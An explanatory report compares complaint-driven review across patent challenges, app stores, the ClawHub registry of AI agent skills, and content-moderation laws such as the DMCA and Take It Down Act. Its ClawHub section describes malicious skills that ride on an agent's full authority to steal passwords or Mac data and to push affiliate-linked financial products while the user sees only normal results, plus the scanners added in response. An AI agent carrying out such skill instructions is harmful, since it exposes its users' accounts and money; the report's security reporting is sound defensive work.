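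A reexamination, however, has no statutory timetable, and the challenger cannot answer most of what the owner tells the examiner. The USPTO has also been granting a smaller share of requests, according to Law360's *As IPRs Wane, Patent Reexam Route Offers Promise And Peril*. Lawyers have been able to file requests without naming their clients, but in July 2026 the USPTO proposed requiring requesters to identify everyone behind a request. The 26 public comments were sharply divided, according to McDermott's *Commenters Split on USPTO Proposal to Require RPI Disclosure for Reexams* (2026). Disclosure would help owners spot repeat challengers, but it could also deter a small company from objecting to a patent before the owner has noticed the company.

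### The judges' return and the pending rule

On 16 November 2026, panels of Board judges resumed deciding whether petitions are strong enough for a trial. Squires still screens each petition first and can refuse it on discretionary grounds. *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026), the memo announcing the change, reports that the USPTO refused about 60% of petitions at the discretionary stage in June 2025 and 15% in September 2026. Squires and Duffy credit challengers with adapting to the criteria Squires set out in a precedential decision in May.

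The fall to 15% helps anyone who still files, but many challengers had stopped filing by then. Unified Patents found that petitions in the third quarter of 2026 were slightly above the previous quarter's record low and more than 75% below any earlier year. If filings recover now that the judges are back, the share of petitions that pass the first stage will better indicate how open the Board is to challenges.

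Squires can also change direction again fairly easily. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit held that an earlier framework for discretionary denials was a statement of policy, so the USPTO had not needed to consult the public on it (National Law Review, *USPTO Director IPR Institution Discretion Survives APA Challenge*, 2026). A formal regulation would be harder for a later director to reverse, which is one reason both sides care so much about the rule the USPTO proposed in October 2025.

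The USPTO's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2025) would restrict inter partes review in three ways:

- A challenger would have to give up arguing in any other proceeding that the invention was old or obvious, if the Board begins a trial.
- The Board could not review a claim, meaning one of the numbered statements that define what a patent covers, if a court, the US International Trade Commission or the USPTO itself had already upheld it against such a challenge.
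- The Board could not begin a review if one of those bodies was likely to rule on the claim first.

Only the director could make exceptions, in "extraordinary circumstances" such as when someone had brought an earlier challenge in bad faith to block later ones. Newly discovered publications would not qualify.

The public could comment on the proposed rule until 2 December 2025. A White House agency has since been reviewing it and has met dozens of times with supporters and opponents, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*. In October 2026 the Innovation Alliance, a patent owners' group, urged the administration to finalize the rule (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*). The rule is not yet final.

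### Too many challenges or too few

Patent owners argue that inventors often need investment to turn an idea into a product, and that investors will hesitate if each new opponent can reopen the question of a patent's validity. C4IP points out that an owner's win at the Board stops only the losing challenger and its associates from raising the same grounds again. Defending three petitions through a hearing would cost about $1 million. For a company with one product and one patent, even a single case could use up the whole year's budget.

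Owners have some good evidence that this happens. According to the USPTO, 54% of all petitions since the procedure began challenged a patent that drew more than one petition. That figure includes the first petition against each such patent, so C4IP's figure is a better measure of repetition: 35% of petitions challenged a patent that an earlier petition had already targeted. In more than 80% of inter partes reviews, the challenger also disputed the patent's validity in a parallel lawsuit, though this figure comes from a 2016 study. Small companies and individuals had originally obtained 30% of the challenged patents, compared with 16% of a matched group. Some had since sold their patents, and C4IP defends such sales, arguing that the prospect of one helps attract investors.

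The USPTO supports the owners' case with a calculation. If 70% of experienced practitioners would uphold a claim, and each review amounts to asking one of them at random, the claim has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of surviving two reviews. But Board trials have three judges. If each independently has a 70% chance of upholding the claim, a majority will do so 78% of the time, and the claim will survive two trials 61% of the time. A second trial also helps remove bad patents. A claim that only 30% of practitioners would uphold has a 22% chance of surviving one such trial and a 5% chance of surviving two.

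Challengers' case begins with the patents that the USPTO should never have granted. In *Why Fewer People Are Challenging Bad Patents*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Gedlu and Mullin (2026) describe the Board as an important defence against low-quality software patents that owners use to sue people and companies. Unified Patents cites a study estimating that inter partes review directly saved more than $5 billion between 2014 and 2024. Presumably patent owners would otherwise have collected much of that money in damages or royalties, so whether the savings benefited the public depends on how many of the patents were bad.

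The USPTO replies that companies accused of infringement can still dispute a patent's validity in court, and that others can sue first. But suing first requires a real dispute with the owner, which a company that is only worried about a patent may not have. Both options cost more than a challenge at the Board and require stronger proof, so the "holdup" licensing that Lemley described remains possible.

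Challengers also object that the proposed rule would bind everyone to one party's loss. Bonnett, Sloan and Johnson warn that a third party could bring a weak challenge, lose, and close inter partes review to companies that had no part in the case. The rule would thus encourage companies to file early, before someone else loses with a weak challenge. Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, expects the rule to make challengers choose early and irreversibly between the Board and the courts.

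The USPTO thinks companies challenge patents too often, because a petition can be worth its cost even when the patent is good, if it lowers the royalty they have to pay. Farrell and Merges's argument about free-riding suggests that companies challenge too rarely, since a challenger pays for a victory that its rivals share. Both incentives exist, and the Board's results do not show which is stronger. In fiscal 2025 the Board struck down every claim at issue in 250 of its 387 final decisions and upheld every claim in only 62. That is a high failure rate, but challengers select the patents they think weakest, and the USPTO had already turned away the petitions it thought unlikely to succeed.

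The owners' argument is strongest when a second challenger relies on the same publications as the first, because the Board would be paying three judges to repeat a judgement. It is much weaker when someone finds an old catalogue that no examiner, judge or earlier challenger has seen, but the proposed rule would treat both cases alike.

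## App stores and registries of add-ons for AI agents

Apple and Google examine every app before their stores offer it, so they rely on objectors much less than South Africa's patent office does. But a reviewer sees only part of what an app can do, and the developer may change the app after approval. The companies rely on later monitoring and complaints to find problems the review missed. ClawHub, a registry where people publish add-ons for AI agents, barely checked add-ons before listing them in early 2026.

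### What Apple and Google check first

A developer sends Apple the finished app with a description, screenshots, contact details and, if the app requires a login, a demo account for the reviewer. Each app and update then gets an automated review and a human one, according to Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* prohibit, among other things, pornography, hidden features, copycat apps and anything "just plain creepy".

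Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.09 million, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It cited its performance rules, which cover crashes, missing information and inaccurate descriptions, 1.35 million times, and its safety rules, which include the ban on pornography, 151,159 times. (One rejection can cite several rules.) Over 40% of unresolved issues concern incomplete apps, according to *App Review*, Apple's guide for developers. A formal check would catch some of these faults, such as missing contact details. The low safety figure may only mean that few developers submit unsafe apps, and it doesn't show how many unsafe apps Apple approves.

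Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes, and its human reviewers use generative AI to find malicious patterns. In 2025 it blocked 1.75 million apps from Google Play for breaking its policies. The number of checks doesn't show whether anyone tries the requests that a malicious customer would make.

Both companies also take some information from developers on trust. Age ratings, for example, depend on developers' answers to a questionnaire, which Apple asks them to complete honestly. A wrong answer can stand until somebody notices it, as can a false inventor name on an American patent.

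Apple keeps monitoring apps after it approves them. Its software scans for malware, changes in an app's function and worrying user reviews, and human reviewers decide what to do about suspicious apps. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for "bait-and-switch" changes, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). A developer might, for instance, get a calculator approved and then turn it into a tool for financial fraud.

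People may use an app heavily before Apple removes it. The apps that Apple removed from its EU stores in the first half of 2026 had a total of 259.8 million downloads, according to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*. Many of these apps were probably harmless, since Apple also removes old ones.

### Who can complain about an app

Apple has several complaint routes, with different rules about who can use them:

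| Route | Who can use it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Report a Problem" | A signed-in user who has installed the app | Refunds, poor quality, scams, and offensive or illegal content |
| Content dispute form | The owner of an intellectual property right, or a representative | Infringement of that right |
| "Report a concern", on Apple's site for developers | Apple states no restriction | Safety concerns and breaches of the review guidelines |
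| EU notice portal | Anyone with an EU internet address | Illegal content |

Users can report an App Store app as a scam if they have installed it, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Brings Back ‘Report a Problem’ Option to App Store*. People who avoid installing a suspicious app may therefore be unable to report it. In *How to report an app without downloading it?*, lora105 (2025) asked Apple's user forum how to report a suspected scam app without installing it, and another user replied that the reporting site does not allow this.

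Apple requires claimants to declare under penalty of perjury that they own the right or represent its owner, according to its *Dispute Forms*. Apple's *App Store Content Dispute* says the company then usually forwards the claim to the app's provider and asks the two sides to settle it. Apple may therefore never examine the app. Google also has a copyright complaint form for apps, according to Sensor Tower's *How To File An App Copyright Infringement Complaint With Apple And Google*.

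Rights owners complain most, probably because they have money at stake and can recognise their own work. Apple received 2,120 notices through its EU system in the first half of 2025, and 1,517 of them alleged an intellectual property violation. Apple acted on 496 notices, with a median time of four days. It removed 48,205 apps from its EU stores in the same period, mostly outdated ones, so only a small share of the removals can have begun with a notice.

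People harmed by an app they don't use have a much harder time complaining. Suppose a woman finds a fake nude picture of herself in a group chat. A classmate made it by uploading her holiday photo to an app, but nothing in the picture identifies the app. The classmate got what he wanted and has no reason to complain. Even if she learns the app's name, she would have to install it to use "Report a Problem", and she can't use the dispute form because she owns no right in the app. She can use the EU portal only if she is in Europe, and she is unlikely to look for help on a website for developers. She may do better to ask a social platform to remove the picture, because getting the app banned would mostly protect other people.

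A more open complaint route can be abused. In August 2026, Apple briefly removed the messaging app Telegram after someone planted illegal content on it and reported it anonymously, according to PPC Land.

### The Tech Transparency Project's tests

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), part of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, looked for apps that make nonconsensual nude images. Its researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", then tested dozens of the top results and dozens of apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared.

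Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026, identified 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store. Since 38 were in both, there were 64 different apps. The researchers tested only the apps' free features, using AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They asked image and video generators to undress a clothed woman, and face-swap apps to put her face on a naked body.

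TTP's broad definition included apps that showed the woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing, and some that the researchers could not test for free but that advertised such effects on their home screens. The totals are therefore higher than the number of apps that produced a nude picture in a test. But many of the examples were blatant. The video app DreamFace, which Apple's store rated suitable for nine-year-olds, turned a picture of a woman in a sweater into a video of her dancing topless.

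Both companies asked TTP for its list but declined to comment to TTP. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers that they risked removal. TTP counted 27 removals, and Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies* gave 25, probably from an earlier TTP tally. Google first told CNBC that it had suspended several apps, and within hours it had removed 31.

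The second test appeared in April, in Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. This time the researchers set up new accounts, searched for "nudify", "undress", "deepfake", "deepnude", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW", and downloaded the top ten results for each term, including ads. After removing duplicates, they had 46 apps from Apple's store and 49 from Google's. Of these, 18 of the Apple apps and 20 of the Google apps could undress women or show them in minimal clothing. The stores' search suggestions led to nine more on Apple's and two more on Google's.

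Apple removed 15 apps after TTP and Bloomberg News shared their findings, and Google removed seven. Apple again declined to comment. A Google spokesperson said the company had suspended many of the apps and was continuing enforcement, and that "when violations of our policies are reported to us, we investigate". This is essentially review on objection, though Google also runs 10,000 checks on each app.

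### Why the first check missed them

Apple removed about 60% of the apps on TTP's January list and Google about 56%, so both companies apparently agreed that many of them broke the rules. All of those apps had presumably passed review. A reviewer may have seen an ordinary photo editor and never tested whether it would undress people. The developer may not have known that it would, especially if another company supplied the AI model. One developer in Tokyo, whose app used Elon Musk's Grok, told TTP "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content".

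This explanation is less convincing for apps that advertised the feature. WonderSnap, which was in both stores, had a video template called "tear clothes". Google Play ran an ad for an app with an "AI remove clothes" template, whose instructions called for a photo of a real person. Developers can sometimes add templates after approval, so these cases don't prove that a reviewer saw the feature and approved it. But later monitoring also missed them, and TTP found many of its examples by searching for an obvious word. Either company could run the same searches every week for very little money.

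Apple also sells the ads in its store and reviews them before placing them. In three of TTP's seven April searches, the top result on Apple's store was an ad for an app that could digitally undress people.

Besides the removals, the complaints led to changes in some apps. When TTP retested DreamFace and the face-swap app RemakeFace for its April report, the apps no longer produced nudes, although they still put women in bikinis. The Polish developer of a dress-up app released a fix for its Android version the day it replied to TTP, and admitted that the iPhone version needed more work. But TTP still found many offending apps in its April searches, which suggests that the companies had dealt mainly with the apps on the list.

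There is disagreement about whether some of the apps that stayed up break the rules. A lawyer for the face-swap app Reface said Google had investigated it after the January report and found that it complied with every policy. Kindroid, which makes AI companions, argued that a picture of someone in swimwear is not sexual content. TTP thinks such pictures break Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people.

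Apple and Google take a commission of up to 30% on in-app purchases, and TTP suggests this may have made them less vigilant. The January apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. If that is what customers paid, the two companies' combined share was at most about $35 million, and much of it must have come from people making harmless pictures. Apple's services business brought in $30.7 billion in one quarter of 2026. The commission means neither company loses money by being slow to act, but it seems too small to explain why they left these apps up.

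TTP was an unusual objector because it had staff to run the tests and reporters ready to publish the results. In 2025, Apple removed 360 apps worldwide under its rule against sexual and pornographic content. One list from the nonprofit led to 28 removals, equal to about 8% of that number. In May 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies over these apps.

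### AI-built apps and slower reviews

AI coding tools let people with little or no programming experience make apps by describing what they want. Developers added almost 560,000 new apps to Apple's store in the first half of 2026, compared with around 600,000 in all of 2025, according to research firm Sensor Tower's figures, cited in TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*. Downloads rose by only 2%.

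Because there are many more apps but hardly any more downloads, the average new app probably has fewer users. That limits the harm a bad app can do to its customers, but it also leaves fewer people who might report it. An app that generates fake nude images of people can hurt someone even if it has only one user.

By October, small and mid-sized game studios were complaining that Apple took weeks to approve new apps. One studio had five apps that had each waited more than a week, though Google had approved all five within 24 hours. Another said its rejections looked automated and were based on mistakes about its games. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) reported these complaints and attributed the delays to a surge in AI-made apps. It did not name the studios because they feared harming their relationship with Apple.

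Apple replied that it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, in an average of 1.5 days, or 14 hours for minor updates. Both accounts could be accurate. Apple said it gives priority to updates of existing apps, and many quick updates can keep the average low even if some new apps wait a long time. In its guide for developers, Apple promises to review 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours, but in July it told *The New York Times* that it approves 90% of apps within 48 hours.

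The weekly figure is more than double the 2025 average of about 175,000. Over roughly the same time, the number of content moderators Apple reported in its EU filings rose 15%, from 596 to 687. Those totals include staff who handle ads and rights disputes, so they are a poor measure of how many people review new apps. Still, human review probably hasn't kept pace, and Apple says it has expanded automation. It has also added safeguards against developers who resubmit an app without fixing the problem.

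Faster automated review may be enough to catch crashes and missing links. It would be less effective against the apps TTP found unless the software also tested what apps can do. AI agents could perhaps run such tests with little effort, since TTP's own tests needed little more than a photo and a one-sentence request.

### Flathub's ban on AI-coded apps

Flathub, an app store for Linux computers, relies on volunteers to review submissions. In June 2026 it banned AI-coded apps. The volunteers risked having to read large amounts of code that the submitter had never read, and to explain problems to AI agents that replied confidently without fixing them.

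The Linux developer Evangelos Paterakis then looked up 120 projects that Flathub had rejected for heavy AI use. Their developers had stopped work on 88 of them, or 73%, and had often deleted the code. Sneddon (2026), in *Flathub's AI slop ban looks like it was the right call*, takes this as support for the ban but notes that the study was not rigorous and that people often abandon hobby projects.

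Without knowing how many human-written apps their developers abandoned over the same months, nobody can say how much of the 73% is due to AI. Rejection may also have caused some of it, since developers who cannot reach Flathub's users have less reason to continue. The result still modestly supports the volunteers' case. If most of these developers would have quit anyway, reviewing their apps would have used scarce time on software that soon had no maintainer.

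The ban also excluded the 32 projects whose authors kept going, and some of those may be good. It can't catch every AI-coded app either, because volunteers apply the "AI Slop" label by hand when they see signs such as a submitter answering feedback with a chatbot. Someone who has an AI write the code but replies personally may well get through.

### ClawHub, a registry for AI agents

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can run on their own computers. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions for particular tasks, such as comparing bank accounts. They get these skills from a registry called ClawHub. In February 2026, anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub if they had an account at least a week old on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A banned publisher could open another account and publish again after seven days.

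A skill can act with all the authority of the agent that runs it, which may include access to the user's files and accounts, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In the registry's first weeks, the security firm Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. Another firm, Koi Security, documented 341 malicious skills.

ClawHub lets signed-in users report a skill for being malicious, impersonating someone, having a misleading description or needing undeclared permissions, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Staff may hide the skill while they investigate and can ban its publisher, who may appeal. Users who abuse reporting can face action against their own accounts. If a skill only has a security flaw in its code, ClawHub tells users to contact the publisher, because it does not maintain other people's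 skills.

People can object only to problems they notice, and most users won't notice a problem with an add-on because the agent follows the add-on's instructions while the user sees only the result. Suppose someone installs a skill that summarises market news and also copies saved passwords. The summaries arrive every morning and look fine. If a thief empties an account two months later, the victim has little reason to suspect the skill, and may have installed a dozen others since.

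Some harms are invisible even to a user who watches closely. Unit 42 found a skill that gave financial advice and recommended products through links that earned its publisher money. A user would see a plausible recommendation and have no way to tell that another product might have suited them better.

Security researchers filled the gap by reading the skills themselves. Their employers sell protection against the threats they find, so they have a commercial reason to publicise them. The researchers' reports in February led ClawHub to add two automated scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan, and to block downloads of skills flagged as malicious. ClawHub thus moved partly from relying on complaints to checking submissions itself.

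Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, including two that stole data from Mac computers. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. The count comes from one team, so it gives no reliable estimate of how many others remained.

Another security firm, JFrog, had publicly described one of the five in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. In June ClawHub announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA would also help screen skills. NVIDIA's analysis tool is to run on every skill, and ClawHub and NVIDIA are working on documentation of what each one does, which could help users notice when a skill does something else.

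## Content moderation that waits for a report

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would rely more on users to report less severe violations of its rules before it acted. Until then its software had searched posts for most kinds of rule-breaking. The software would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams.

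Meta said it made the change because it was removing too many posts that broke no rules. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the admission that automated flagging had caused all sorts of errors, but also urged the company to cover more languages "instead of allowing more hateful speech".

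Other groups were more hostile. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, objected that Meta would leave most hate speech for users to report. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including bullying and incitement to violence. An essay in Tech Policy Press, *How Meta turned its back on human rights*, accused the company of breaking its own human rights commitments.

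Whether a post gets reported depends on who sees it. Someone who receives an insult will often report it. A racist joke in a private group whose members all enjoy such jokes may stay up for years because the people it demeans never see it.

### What Meta's figures show

Meta says it halved wrongful removals in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. The company had switched off automated systems that made too many errors and required more certainty before removing content.

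Meta's removals also fell by as much as half, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, and the company found a smaller share of violations before a user reported them. It still took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025.

Removing fewer posts reduces mistakes even if the remaining decisions are no better. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test of judgement. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide figures of over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. Even a rise from 80% to 90% would only halve the number of mistakes if Meta removed as many posts as before. Removing fewer posts therefore probably accounts for much of the 75% cut in mistakes, although that figure covers only the United States.

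The number of mistakes also remained large. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day. By mid-2026, precision had reached around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

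Precision takes no account of harmful posts that stay up. For those, Meta estimates "prevalence", the share of all views that go to content breaking its rules. Reviewers label a sample of content to produce this number, so it can pick up violations that nobody reports. Meta has described prevalence as largely unchanged in report after report, with a few exceptions each time. One of the exceptions keeps recurring:

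| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for reviewers, which affect how they label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
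| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Over eighteen months the figure roughly tripled. Meta acknowledged that some of the first rise, in early 2025, came from its effort to make fewer mistakes. The later figures are harder to interpret because the measurement changed, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said AI tools would help measure prevalence in future reports. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose much less in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. But prevalence is a poor guide to that kind of harm, because a post that torments one teenager may get only a few dozen views.

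Newer AI may weaken the case for waiting. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta is describing its own systems, but if the results hold up, it can search for violations and still leave innocent posts alone.

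### Three laws on complaints

Meta can change its own rules at any time. Laws in the United States and the European Union require platforms to act on certain complaints, but the laws differ greatly in who may complain.

The oldest of these laws is the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Websites can avoid liability for what their users post if they respond properly to copyright owners' notices, as the law firm Gordon Feinblatt explains in *Complying With DMCA Copyright Takedown Notices May Still Be Worthwhile*. Since 19 May 2026, the American *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required platforms to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person depicted. The EU's Digital Services Act covers illegal content of every kind.

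| | DMCA | Take It Down Act | Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can complain | The copyright owner or an agent | The person depicted or someone they authorise | Anyone |
| What the notice must contain | Signature, the work, the location of the copy, contact details, a good-faith statement, and a declaration of authority under penalty of perjury | Signature, the location of the image, contact details, and a brief good-faith statement that it is not consensual | Reasons why the content is illegal, its location, a good-faith statement and usually a name and email address |
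| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | A "timely" decision, with priority for trusted flaggers |
| Remedy for the poster | A counter-notice, after which the platform restores the post in 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues | None in the Act | A statement of reasons, a free internal complaint, an outside dispute body, and the courts |
| Sanction for false notices | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | None in the removal provisions | Suspension of people who often send clearly unfounded notices |

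The perjury declaration in a DMCA notice applies only to the sender's authority to act for the copyright owner, so someone can make it truthfully and still be wrong about the infringement. The poster can respond with a counter-notice, but it must give the poster's name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, which may deter anyone who posts anonymously.

A platform that refuses a copyright notice gives up the DMCA's protection for that post. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made it less risky for some companies to refuse a doubtful notice when it ruled for the internet provider Cox against Sony. Gordon Feinblatt says the decision shields certain internet service providers from liability, but warns other businesses against ignoring notices until they know whether it covers them.

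European law does more to help people who lack the money or knowledge to complain. Platforms must deal first with notices from *trusted flaggers*, which are organisations that a national regulator has recognised as expert and independent of the platforms. These organisations don't have to be victims of the content they report. Both the poster and the person who sent the notice can challenge a platform's decision, first through its internal complaints system and then before a certified dispute body. If the user wins there, the platform pays the body's fees, but the body cannot force the platform to comply. Small companies are exempt from most of these extra duties. Meta says its EU reports include the user and trusted flagger reports that led to removals or restrictions, which lets outsiders see whether these notices have any effect.

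### One fake image and the 48-hour deadline

Suppose the classmate who used an app to turn the woman's holiday photo into a fake nude now posts the picture on an American social platform. It appears at once because the platform doesn't check whether she agreed. A friend sees it that evening and sends her the link.

She has no account there, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duties, says in its guidance that the Act protects people without one. It also advises platforms to give them an easy way to complain. She types her name as a signature, pastes the link, gives her email address and states that she did not consent. The platform should send her a tracking number. It has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to take down the picture, and it must make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies".

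The platform can do little to confirm that she is the woman in the picture, and it has little reason to try. It could face a penalty of $53,088 for each violation, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes an image in good faith because the publication appeared unlawful. Even a 1% chance of the full penalty is an expected cost of $531, probably more than the platform will ever earn from the post. It will almost certainly delete the picture, which is the right result in her case.

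If the platform does nothing, she can report it at TakeItDown.ftc.gov (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The FTC opened that site on the day enforcement began, and had written to 15 large companies the week before to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026). The classmate may also face up to two years in prison if prosecutors can show that he meant to harm her or did harm her.

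Two legal questions could still hinder her. The criminal part of the Act distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that a court could therefore exclude AI-made images from the 48-hour duty. The opposite reading, which the FTC has adopted, looks stronger because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The platform could also argue that Section 230, the American law that shields websites from many claims over users' posts, protects it from the FTC. The Act does not say how it interacts with Section 230.

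Copies are a more practical worry. If the classmate crops the picture and posts it again, it may no longer count as an identical copy, and she may have to send another request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that it is unclear how far platforms must go to look for copies. The FTC suggests "hashing", in which software computes a digital fingerprint of a removed image and blocks later uploads that match it. Platforms can share these fingerprints through StopNCII.org, a service for adults, so one complaint can help on several sites.

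Suppose nobody tells her about the picture. The friend could use the platform's ordinary report button, but that would not trigger the 48-hour deadline, because the friend has no authority to act for her. Strangers on a forum she never visits may not know who she is. The platform could leave the picture up for years without breaching its duty under the Act, and its record of removal requests would be the same as if the picture did not exist. Hashing would not help, since it requires an image that someone has already identified.

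The platform's own software might find the picture, and Meta's software now detects nudity more often than it did. But on a site that allows pornography, a fake nude of a student looks much like permitted content, and software that recognises nudity cannot determine whether she consented. In the EU, the friend or a trusted flagger could notify the platform without her authority, but they would have to explain why the picture was illegal.

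### Falsehoods with no particular victim

A fake nude has an obvious person to object to it, but an AI-made video of a missile destroying a hospital that was never hit does not. No patient died, so no family can complain, and the video doesn't use anyone's intimate image or copyrighted work. Anyone in the EU could send a notice about the video, but it isn't necessarily illegal just because it is false.

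A misleading image may leave each of its millions of viewers only slightly worse informed, so each has little reason to complain. Such images can also spread during a conflict faster than anyone can verify them or a platform can act, the human rights group WITNESS said in comments to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The group's recommendations included better detection, clearer labels and more fact-checking.

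In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme with outside organisations in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate short corrections that appear on misleading posts. Users can also request a note when they report something. Any user can therefore object to a post, and people who enjoy correcting others may take part even if they have no personal stake. But a note leaves the post online and can only reach people who see the post after the note appears.

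### False complaints

A platform that removes a post whenever it receives a notice in proper form has moved the formal check from the post to the objection. The notice takes effect by default, and nobody checks whether it is true unless the poster objects.

Moderation that waits for a report can produce odd results. In *A First-Hand Look at the Messy Underbelly of DMCA 512(c) Takedowns*, the law professor Goldman (2026) describes a February 2026 email from the document site Scribd. The site had responded to a copyright notice by taking down a court injunction that he had uploaded in January 2011. US federal court orders are not protected by copyright, so a brief look at the file should have raised doubts about the notice.

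Other senders deliberately make false claims. In one common fraud, somebody copies a critical news article to another website, gives the copy an earlier date, and asks Google to remove the real article for copyright infringement. *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024), by Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank that had been targeted itself, traced one such campaign through the odd phrase "completely infringing". A search of Lumen, an archive of takedown requests, found 180 notices with identical text from fake companies calling themselves a "Media Corporation".

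Google sued companies over fraudulent notices in 2023, but the abuse has evidently continued. In mid-2026, the British trade magazine Press Gazette lost content from Google's results for the second time after such notices, according to Search Engine Roundtable. In the opinion article *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, Butler (2026) accuses politicians of using copyright notices to hide critical reporting.

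A recent ruling makes it harder to punish people who send bad DMCA takedown notices. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posted excerpts from recordings of city meetings, and takedown notices temporarily shut down its YouTube channel. The group sued, and a federal court held that a copyright owner needs only a subjective belief that someone has infringed, even if that belief is unreasonable and self-serving. EFF, which represents the group, says in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) that it will appeal. If the ruling stands, people who send notices without considering whether they are right will escape the DMCA's penalty, which will apply only to those who can be shown to have lied.

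The Take It Down Act does even less to deter false complaints. Someone could demand the removal of a lawful news photograph by claiming to be the person in it, and the Act gives the photographer no procedure for getting it restored. Critics raised this danger before the Act took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service. No comparable count of false requests under the Act is available yet, so most of the evidence on abuse still comes from copyright.

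How often people contest copyright removals depends on what contesting involves. On YouTube, uploaders sent counter-notices in response to over 7% of the removal requests made through its public web form in the second half of 2023, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The rest cannot all be counted as correct, any more than unappealed insurance denials can. In 2025, YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of web form requests probably involved a false claim of ownership. Attempted abuse was over ten times as common through the web form as through YouTube's other copyright removal tools, some of which are open only to selected users.

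Complainants often give up when they have to pay for a ruling. YouTube also runs Content ID, which automatically matches videos against files from copyright owners. If an uploader keeps disputing a match, YouTube eventually restores the video, and the owner has to sue to get it removed again. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached that point, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit. Many of the abandoned claims may have been valid, since a lawsuit can easily cost more than a video is worth, but having to sue forces owners to decide which claims matter to them.

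Automation explains much of the growth in copyright notices, but that doesn't show that generative AI does. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search received more than five billion removal requests in 2025, compared with 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier. Most of the recent spike came from one anti-piracy company, Link-Busters. Many of the addresses it and others reported were not in Google's index. A simple program can produce requests like these without a language model.

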